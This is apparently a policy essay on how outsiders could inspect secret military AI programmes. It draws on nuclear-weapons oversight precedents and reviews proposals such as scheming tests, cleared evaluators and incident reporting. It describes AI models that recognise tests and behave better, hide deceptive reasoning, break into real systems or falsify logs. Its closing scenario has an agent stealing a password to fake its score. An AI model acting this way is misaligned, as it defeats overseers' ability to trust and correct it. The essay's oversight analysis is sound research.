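The second mistake was the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, the Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by about 1960, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, and worked up to 70 hours a week on how to deter a surprise attack. According to Ellsberg, a secret 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, compared with about 40 American ones. The Soviet leadership had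 decided in 1958 not to build a large force.

Army and Navy analysts had doubted the gap but were sidelined. Officials classified the corrected estimate above top secret, so most of the people who had planned around the gap couldn't read it. Ellsberg later blamed his own clearances for the error, because the secret estimates had seemed much more authoritative than anything public.

However, secret work also helped correct the mistake, since American reconnaissance satellites supplied much of the evidence for the new estimate. Intelligence estimates can also be too low. Many American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to copy the atomic bomb, but it took four years. Still, anyone who cites a rival's secret progress to justify shorter tests, or an AI Manhattan Project, is relying on estimates of this kind. Few people can check them, and those who can may have budgets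 that depend on the result.

### The Drell panel

In 1990 the public learned that America's nuclear weapons laboratories had safety concerns about several weapons. The laboratories wanted the Air Force to stop loading one type of nuclear missile onto bombers standing ready on runways, and wanted urgent changes to nuclear artillery shells. The House Armed Services Committee asked three senior physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, to review the safety of the country's nuclear weapons. All three were experienced government advisers, and one had run the Livermore laboratory. They were outsiders mainly because they reported to Congress.

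The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) found that serious problems had gone unaddressed even though people in the programme had known about them for at least ten years. An earlier presidential group had found a similar delay. In 1973, engineers had identified ways to make existing weapons safer, but the government didn't begin modifying them until 1984.

Military priorities explain much of the delay. An ordinary explosive inside a warhead will probably detonate in a plane crash and scatter plutonium. A safer explosive was available, but it has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so the warhead must be heavier or less powerful. During the Cold War, officials usually put range and explosive power first.

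The internal safety groups were also badly placed to object. The service that used a weapon always chaired the two groups that reviewed it, and most of their members usually reported to that service. An officer who insisted on a safer but weaker warhead might annoy the people who decided on promotions. Drell and the others recommended a separate "red team" to look for dangers in each weapon. The team would exclude anyone who had helped develop the weapon, and it could take unresolved disputes to the secretaries of defense and energy. Each of the two design laboratories would lead the review of the other's warheads.

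They also wanted the programme to prove that a weapon was safe, rather than accept a lack of evidence that it was unsafe. That rule could have helped the planners of Castle Bravo when they lost track of the debris from 1952. The safety cases that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would apply the same rule to AI.

The panel put its findings on individual weapons in a classified section and published the rest. The public could therefore learn that the safety process was slow and conflicted without learning how to set off a warhead. By the middle of the decade, even *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, from the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, judged that most of the panel's concerns had been resolved. This was partly because the Cold War had ended and the military had retired many older weapons it no longer needed.

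The internal system partly worked. The United States has never had an accidental nuclear explosion, and Drell's panel found no accident since 1968 in which a US weapon had scattered plutonium. The panel praised this record but warned that luck might have contributed. The outsiders' main achievement was to make officials act on dangers that insiders had already found. That is an encouraging precedent for having cleared outsiders examine offensive AI, but it is weaker evidence that they would find a fault every insider had missed.

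### A safety board inside the weapons complex

The factories and laboratories that make nuclear weapons have had a permanent outside check for much longer. In the 1980s the Energy Department ran these sites and policed their safety itself. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says* reported that congressional investigators had found the sites full of hazards to workers and neighbours, and had blamed pressure to produce more weapons. The next year Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the model for Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed AI board.

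GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) describes a board with about 110 staff that oversees roughly 100 facilities at ten sites and bases inspectors permanently at five. The law requires the Energy Department and its contractors to give the board prompt and "unfettered" access to the buildings, people and information it needs. The board can't fine the department or shut down a plant, but it can make formal recommendations, which it must publish for comment and which the energy secretary must answer in writing. It can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas, according to DNFSB's *Board Tools*.

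Some of the board's findings concern problems that people inside a project easily overlook. The designers of a new plutonium plant in South Carolina assumed that workers would see or smell a spill or fire and leave before radiation reached them. The board pointed out that the department didn't assume this at its other plutonium plants, and asked for an explanation. At Los Alamos, the board found that planners hadn't analysed some possible accidents in transporting radioactive materials, such as a vehicle going off a cliff. Neither finding required the board to reveal a weapon design.

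Since 2025, however, the board has lost much of its power without any change to the law that created it. By August 2025 only two of its five seats were filled, and in October only one was. That month, The Spokesman-Review reported that the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations by January unless the president and the Senate filled some seats. It still had only one member in July.

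The board's access to information worsened over the same period. It must tell Congress every six months about any written requests that the energy secretary has denied. In July 2025, the acting chairman, Summers (2025), reported none. Six months later, Lee (2026), the only remaining member, again reported no formal denials but complained of slow answers. In a further letter, Lee told the department that it had supplied only one of the five items on Lee's list by April. The department then openly refused eight requests in the first half of 2026.

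ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* quotes Lee as calling these problems the most significant in the board's history. Because of them, the board couldn't review the electrical testers that workers at the Pantex plant in Texas rely on to keep stray electricity away from nuclear explosives. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that at the Nevada nuclear site, the board couldn't get unredacted reports, operational databases or schedules of highly hazardous work. The Department of Energy (2026) says that it tracks and answers the board's requests and typically supplies more than 3,000 documents a year, but those documents don't help an inspector who needs a schedule that isn't among them.

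The public has also lost access to some of the board's reporting. The board used to publish weekly reports from its resident inspectors, but in July it suspended many routine reports, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026).

The board is good evidence that outsiders can inspect secret work for decades and find dangers that insiders have missed. It is also evidence that an administration can easily weaken such a check by leaving seats empty and answering requests slowly or not at all. The duty to report denials to Congress has held up better than the right of access. The board still didn't get its documents, but Congress and the public learned from the reports that it wasn't getting them.

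### What the surviving record leaves out

These cases can't be used to estimate how often insiders fail, because secrecy affects which cases become public. Suppose secret programmes make 100 grave mistakes and insiders catch 90 of them in time. Five of the ten they miss injure people outside and become public, and officials disclose only two of the 90 they catch. The public then knows of five failures and two successes, so insiders appear to fail 71 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

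Selective disclosure can also make insiders look better than they are. Suppose they catch only 50 of 100 mistakes. If officials publish 25 of the catches and only two of the failures come out, insiders will appear to catch 93 per cent of mistakes. The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak might have stayed hidden if the Soviet Union had survived and the pathologists had handed over all their samples.

The surviving documents are also biased. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the military task force that ran Castle Bravo kept thorough records partly to protect the government from legal claims. Some of those records became public only after a review in 2004, fifty years after the test. The selection effect is most extreme for the ignition problem. If the physicists had been wrong, nobody would be alive to record the failure, so the later published calculation is much better evidence that they were right than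 the world's survival is.

The findings of the Drell panel and the safety board suffer less from this problem, because they didn't depend on accidents becoming public. The panel examined the safety process for the whole stockpile, and the board's resident inspectors wrote reports whether or not anything had gone wrong. Their findings are therefore a fairer guide to ordinary practice in a secret programme, where known problems often go unfixed for a long time. No comparable body has published a review of secret offensive AI.

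### Warheads and models under inspection

A warhead behaves the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. If engineers find that the explosive in one warhead detonates in a fire, they can assume that the same explosive in another will too. A capable AI model, however, may recognise a test and behave better during it, so inspectors with the same access and independence as the Drell panel could still be wrong about an AI agent. In this respect, the nuclear cases probably make inspection look easier than it will be for AI.

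Nuclear and biological accidents also leave physical evidence that a government can't easily remove. Fallout landed on a Japanese boat, and investigators traced the Sverdlovsk deaths to the laboratory by mapping where the victims had lived and worked. A hacking agent that deletes its victim's logs may leave no such evidence.

In other ways AI is easier to check than nuclear weapons. Testers can copy an agent and rerun it as often as they like, whereas nobody could keep repeating the Castle Bravo test with slightly different winds. They can also replace a faulty model much faster than the military can rebuild a warhead. But this speed won't help much if officials don't want to make the repair, and the eleven-year delay over safer warheads had more to do with priorities than with engineering.

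People, unlike warheads, behave differently when someone inspects them. A plant manager who expects a visit can postpone a risky job or tidy up. This is one reason for the safety board to keep inspectors on site and ask for schedules of dangerous work, so the inspectors can watch the real job. For the same reason, inspectors of an AI agent would need records of its real operations, which are usually the most secret part of the programme.

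## Ways to check secret systems without exposing them

A hacking agent's logs may list the enemy networks it entered and the flaws it used to get in. Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to let someone inspect such records without making them public.

The value of each proposal depends on four things: whether the checker answers to the people who build or use the system; whether the checker can see only the model's outputs or also its reasoning, logs and attached tools; whether the checker can stop anything; and what the public learns. No proposal does well on all four.

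### Tests written into contracts

Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies scheming in AI models, wants the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to add checks for scheming to their existing testing process. Its October 2025 plan uses two kinds of test. Scheming evaluations put a model in situations where it could deceive its operators or get around their controls, and record whether it does. Control evaluations assume that the model may be scheming undetected, and check whether the safeguards around it would contain the damage and whether people could still switch it off.

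Developmental testers would run both kinds of test before operational testers repeated them, at first with unclassified information and few permissions, then with higher stakes. If the system behaved in a worrying way, it would go back to the developmental testers. Before testing starts, the agency would also write down the results it expects, which would make it harder to relax the standard afterwards.

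Apollo thinks agencies can act without waiting for new guidance by putting the tests into "other transaction" agreements, flexible contracts for prototypes that are exempt from many ordinary purchasing rules. The Pentagon used one for OpenAI's 2025 contract. A prototype would then succeed only if its failure rate stayed below an agreed limit. If the limit were 1 per cent, testers would need 299 runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that an agent met it. An agent just under that limit could still deceive its operators about 50 times in 5,000 operations.

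This plan offers good access, and it can stop a bad system because an agency can refuse to buy a prototype that doesn't meet its contract. But it offers little independence. The agency that wants the weapon also sets the limit and judges the results, and Apollo doesn't propose an outside tester or a public report. It may still be the easiest proposal to adopt, since it needs no new law and doesn't require sharing secrets with anyone new.

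Pass marks can also backfire. Models often write out their reasoning, and testers sometimes find plans to deceive in it. CNAS warns that if agencies punish suppliers for such reasoning, developers may train their models to stop writing it down, which would hide the deception without stopping it. Contracts would probably work better if they limited what the agent does and let testers read its reasoning without penalising the supplier for what they find.

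### Outsiders with clearances

Besides tests, CNAS wants the government to hire alignment specialists and CAISI to cover alignment. It also wants agencies to use their buying power to support several outside evaluators, because different testers draw different behaviour out of the same model and catch each other's mistakes.

One of its suggestions, which suits secret programmes particularly well, is to have a human red team play the part of a misaligned model. The team would get the model's access, perhaps to email or a code library, and look for ways to do harm without setting off the safeguards. Because the model itself doesn't take part, it can't spoil the exercise by recognising a test.

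CNAS also proposes using the government's existing contracts with AI developers to give experts security clearances in advance and keep them on standby for a crisis. This would save a lot of time, but an expert called in for a crisis involving an OpenAI model might well work for OpenAI.

FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) contains a more detailed plan for cleared evaluators. The plan relies on federally funded research and development centres, non-profit institutions that do research for the government under long-term agreements. It names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff.

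The plan is meant to fix Executive Order 14409. FAS objects that the NSA both helps write the classified hacking benchmark and judges the results, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Under the plan, a developer would give its model to one of the centres, which would test it on isolated computers and keep complete logs. The centre would send its sponsoring agency a classified report rating the model as above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The NSA director would still make the decision. FAS suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

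The centres don't depend on AI companies for money, so they have no stake in whether a company's model passes. That independence is right for judging commercial models, but a military agent needs a checker independent of the military. All four centres' sponsors are agencies that carry out the order, and the centres must fully disclose their work to them. The benchmark also wouldn't show whether the model obeys orders.

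Both problems look fixable. Los Alamos and Livermore are also federally funded centres, but the Energy Department sponsors them, so one of them could test the Army's agents. The government could add Apollo's tests to the benchmark. The centre would then have deep access and more independence, but it still couldn't stop a weapon or tell the public about it.

### Incident reports in two versions

A reporting duty would bring in an outside body only when something goes wrong. It is usually hard to decide what counts as an incident, especially for a weapon that is supposed to do harm. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) offers a good definition. Before releasing a model, its developer would write a "national security case", an evidence-based argument that the model doesn't pose an extreme threat. An incident would be any event that weakens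 a claim in that case, even if nobody gets hurt.

Suppose the case for a hacking agent includes the claim that it enters only the networks on its target list. A single login to an unlisted network would then count as an incident, even if the agent breaks nothing there.

Under Ortega's plan, developers would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Ortega designed the plan for models that companies have released to the public. To extend it to the armed forces, Congress would have to choose an agency outside the military chain of command and give it staff with security clearances.

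The military could then write each report in two versions, much as the Drell panel did for nuclear weapons. The classified version would contain everything needed to find and fix the fault. The unclassified summary could describe the kind of misbehaviour, how often it occurred and whether the underlying model is sold to the public, but leave out the target, the exploit and whatever triggered the fault.

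The summary's reliability would depend heavily on who wrote it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint about a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress after its models broke into real systems. The letter blamed the incidents on "the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and the company later walked it back. Outsiders could dispute that account because Anthropic had published a good deal about what happened, but they couldn't do the same with a similar letter from Cyber Command.

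METR has a partial remedy. Anthropic may redact METR's findings, but METR may then disclose that material was redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusions, but they know how much they are taking on trust. An unclassified military summary would be far more credible if an outsider attached a similar statement about what was withheld and whether it affected the conclusions.

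Developers could also warn each other privately. Latta (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed shielding companies from antitrust law when they share information about AI risks, including models that deceive or evade their overseers. Companies could agree to delay a model if they first notified the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission, and the public would have no right to see the notice. The amendment covers only exchanges between organisations outside the federal government, so it wouldn't help an Army tester warn a company, but a similar arrangement for cleared staff on both sides could allow such warnings.

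### Staff who speak up

People inside a programme may know about a fault that never reaches an official report, and they already have some protected channels for reporting it. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. Under a separate law, members of the armed forces can go to an inspector general or a member of Congress.

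In theory, this is a strong check because the committees can threaten a programme's budget, but officials have obstructed the process before. In August 2019, an inspector general reviewed a complaint that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival, and found it credible. The acting director of national intelligence missed the deadline for forwarding it to the committees, after Justice Department lawyers advised that it wasn't an urgent concern. The committees learned that the complaint existed when the inspector general wrote to them. Congress has since let inspectors general decide for themselves what is urgent, but a president can still dismiss them, as Trump did with this one in 2020.

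The law is also poorly suited to reporting misalignment. It covers serious problems, abuses and breaches of the law in intelligence work. An engineer who saw an agent falsify its log once in 300 runs might doubt that this qualifies. The looser test that Hastings-Woodhouse suggests for dissenters would serve the engineer better. If the agent is part of a compartmented program, the inspector general's staff may need to be granted access before they can hear the details, and they may have nobody who can interpret a model's transcript. The engineer gets no protection for showing the log to an uncleared researcher at another AI company or METR, even though that researcher might understand it best.

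These gaps have attracted little attention. In September 2026 a coalition including ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote to Senate leaders about that summer's AI incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". Its minimum demands included mandatory independent audits, but it mentioned whistleblower protection only among other measures worth considering and didn't mention staff with clearances.

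### Evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act would give the government a permanent presence inside the companies that supply most military AI. Its three House sponsors published an outline in November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would embed government evaluators in AI companies to test models before their release or internal use. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight.

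No other proposal here combines such deep access with so much power to stop a model. An evaluator at OpenAI could find a fault before the model reached a classified network. But the evaluator would not see the tools, targets and further training that the Army added afterwards, or any model that the Army built itself.

The evaluators would be independent of the companies, but they would work for the same administration that wanted to use the models. A commerce secretary who tried to block a model the defense secretary needed might be overruled. The public might not hear about it, since the administration has asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

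Most of the draft's measures would also not start for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Outside auditors may be in place sooner, because Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

Anthropic is already trying something similar voluntarily. In October it gave six METR staff company hardware, desks, and almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has. It also gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

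A hacking unit could host two or three cleared evaluators, much as nuclear weapons plants host the safety board's inspectors. The evaluators would see the finished agent, its orders and its logs. The SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would not provide this much access.

### What METR found in a private report

Some evidence suggests that confidential access changes what outsiders conclude. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted *Risk Report* (2026) on its models. The report rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in the previous report, as a security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

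METR read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples missing from the public version, they also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had looked from outside.

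The confidential material therefore changed the reviewers' view of an important safeguard, though not their overall rating. They only read a longer document and had none of the employee-like access that Anthropic later gave METR's team. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it did neither.

METR's later work on the same report is a second example. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version made this claim with less certainty, giving a central estimate just below two and adding that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models had plausibly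 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Nothing in the public version was false, but an accurate document can still omit something important. Readers of unclassified military summaries should expect the same problem.

These reviews are much weaker evidence that the armed forces would accept such a check. Anthropic invited METR in, and a company that sells AI benefits from an outsider's approval. A hacking unit sells nothing, so it lacks that incentive. METR also reviewed Anthropic's written case about its own models, which is easier to share than the records of an attack on a foreign government.

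### A secret weakness that Britain confirmed

In early December 2026, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to newer cryptography faster. Hashim and colleagues link this to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. In a joint statement on December 5, the two companies said each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

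The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that US officials had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, though it saw no immediate threat.

This is a real case of a second government checking a discovery that could be used for attack, without anyone publishing the discovery. The checkers were British officials, who don't work for the US president. The public learned that the problem was genuine and that the remedy was to switch standards, but attackers didn't get instructions.

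However, mathematics is unusually easy to check in secret. An expert can follow a written proof or try the method on a test message, and the method works equally well whether or not anyone is watching. An agent's obedience can't be checked this way, because it may vary from run to run and improve during a test. The British agency confirmed only the discovery and made no public judgement about whether the models that found it were aligned.

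The two governments also had the same interest, since both rely on the same cryptography and want it replaced. An intelligence agency that had found the same weakness by itself might have kept it secret and used it. By contrast, if an American hacking agent strayed into a hospital's network in a neutral country, the United States would have far less reason to show Britain the logs, and Britain would have less reason to announce what it saw.

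Even this secret was hard to keep completely. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, so anyone looking for the weakness could rule that standard out.

### Evaluators who need permission

A reviewer who wants to be invited back may soften the findings. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, arguing that METR has too few staff and only authority that Anthropic can take away. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

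METR has publicly called Anthropic's reasoning inadequate more than once and kept its access. But each time it also agreed that the risk was low, so nobody knows how Anthropic would treat a reviewer who concluded that the risk was high.

The pressure would be greater in a secret programme. An agency could end an evaluator's career in the field by withdrawing their clearance, and the evaluator couldn't explain the dispute in public. Congress could reduce this pressure by giving evaluators fixed terms, a legal right to records and a duty to report every refusal. The nuclear safety board's recent troubles suggest that the duty to report would be the most durable of the three.

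### The risk of leaks

Each additional person who knows a programme's secrets could leak them. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any year, a programme with 500 staff has a 39.4 per cent chance of at least one leak, and adding five evaluators raises it to 39.7 per cent. In a hacking unit of 40, the same five people would raise the chance from 3.9 to 4.4 per cent. The increase is small in absolute terms, but a commander could fairly point out that the risk has grown by an eighth.

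Outside testers can be targets too. METR (2026), an update on the group's own security, reports that in March attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public models, and that in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A foreign intelligence service would try harder if METR held military secrets.

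Outsiders can also cause accidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four break-ins by the company's models happened in tests that the same outside partner had built.

Most of these risks are smaller if evaluators work on the programme's premises and computers, as METR's six staff do at Anthropic, and take nothing away. They also may not need to see every secret. For example, someone checking whether an agent stayed on its target list could work from code numbers instead of the targets' names.

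Cryptography may eventually reduce the number of people who need to know secrets in order to check a system. CNAS describes techniques that let a developer prove claims about how it trained a model, and wants research on making them work without revealing the developer's secrets. These techniques might let a classified laboratory prove it had left certain data out of a model's training. That would not prove the model was aligned, since a model can learn the wrong goal from acceptable data.

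### Findings that nobody acts on

Officials may not act on a confidential finding. The Drell panel got them to act with the help of Congress and public attention, which a secret report can't generate by itself.

Private criticism sometimes works. In May, METR found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. But rewriting a document is much easier than withdrawing a weapon, and Anthropic knew that METR would publish its criticism.

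A secret programme would need a substitute for that publicity. Congress could require the programme's managers to answer each finding in writing within, say, 30 days, and have the evaluators send unanswered findings straight to the defence committees. Legislators might still do nothing, but managers could no longer keep a finding from them by ignoring it.

### One cheating agent, three arrangements

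Suppose the Army is testing an agent on a sealed copy of an enemy network. The agent is ordered to disable one server, but the exercise has no permitted route to that server. In one run out of 300, the agent finds an instructor's password, uses it to enter the computer that scores the exercise, and marks its mission complete. The agent runs on an adapted version of a model that anyone can buy.

The table compares Apollo's contract tests, the research-centre plan extended to military agents, and a version of Ortega's reporting duty that also covers the armed forces and requires a public summary. The 24-hour deadline comes from a published proposal, and the other times are guesses.

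| | Contract tests | Research centre | Two-version incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees it first? | An Army tester, the same day | An analyst at the centre, within days | An Army tester, the same day |
| When does anyone outside the Army hear? | Perhaps never | Immediately, since the centre is outside the Army | Within 24 hours |
| What does the model's maker learn? | Whatever the Army tells its cleared engineers when it wants a fix | Nothing, unless the sponsor passes the report on | The full account, through cleared engineers, within a week |
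| What do other developers learn? | Nothing | Nothing | The type of fault, within a month |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing | Nothing | A short summary, within three months |
| Who can stop the agent? | The programme manager | The official who receives the report | The agency that receives the report, if Congress gives it the power |

The agent might pass the contract tests, because one failure in 300 runs is a rate of 0.33 per cent, below a limit of 1 per cent. If the contract required 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below the limit, testers who had seen one failure would need 473 runs in total without a second. A manager in a hurry would probably write the simpler rule, which only compares the observed rate with the limit.

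The research centre keeps complete logs, so its analysts are likely to notice the stolen password. But if they follow the FAS plan as written, they are measuring how well the agent hacks, so breaking into the scoring computer could improve its result. They would report the break-in as a fault only if the Army or the sponsor had also asked them to test for obedience.

What the tester must report depends on the safety case. If the Army claimed that the agent reports its results honestly, the tester must report the false score, but if the case covered only damage to outside networks, the tester could reasonably decide that nothing reportable had happened.

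Even a two-sentence public summary would be useful. Researchers at the company without security clearances could learn from it that a military version of their model had tampered with its own score. They could then try to reproduce the fault in the public version without knowing which enemy network the Army had copied.

The process could go faster when there is less to hide. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute publicly reported its July incident on August 4, a week after its staff noticed it.

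Suppose the tester reports the false score and the manager blames a badly designed exercise. Under the contract tests, the complaint goes no further unless the tester reports it to someone above the manager. If the tester works for an intelligence agency and an inspector general finds the complaint credible and urgent, the committees could hear about it within three weeks. Under the incident rules, the outside agency would already have the logs and could judge the manager's explanation. All of this assumes the tester opened the log of a run that the scoring computer had recorded as a success.
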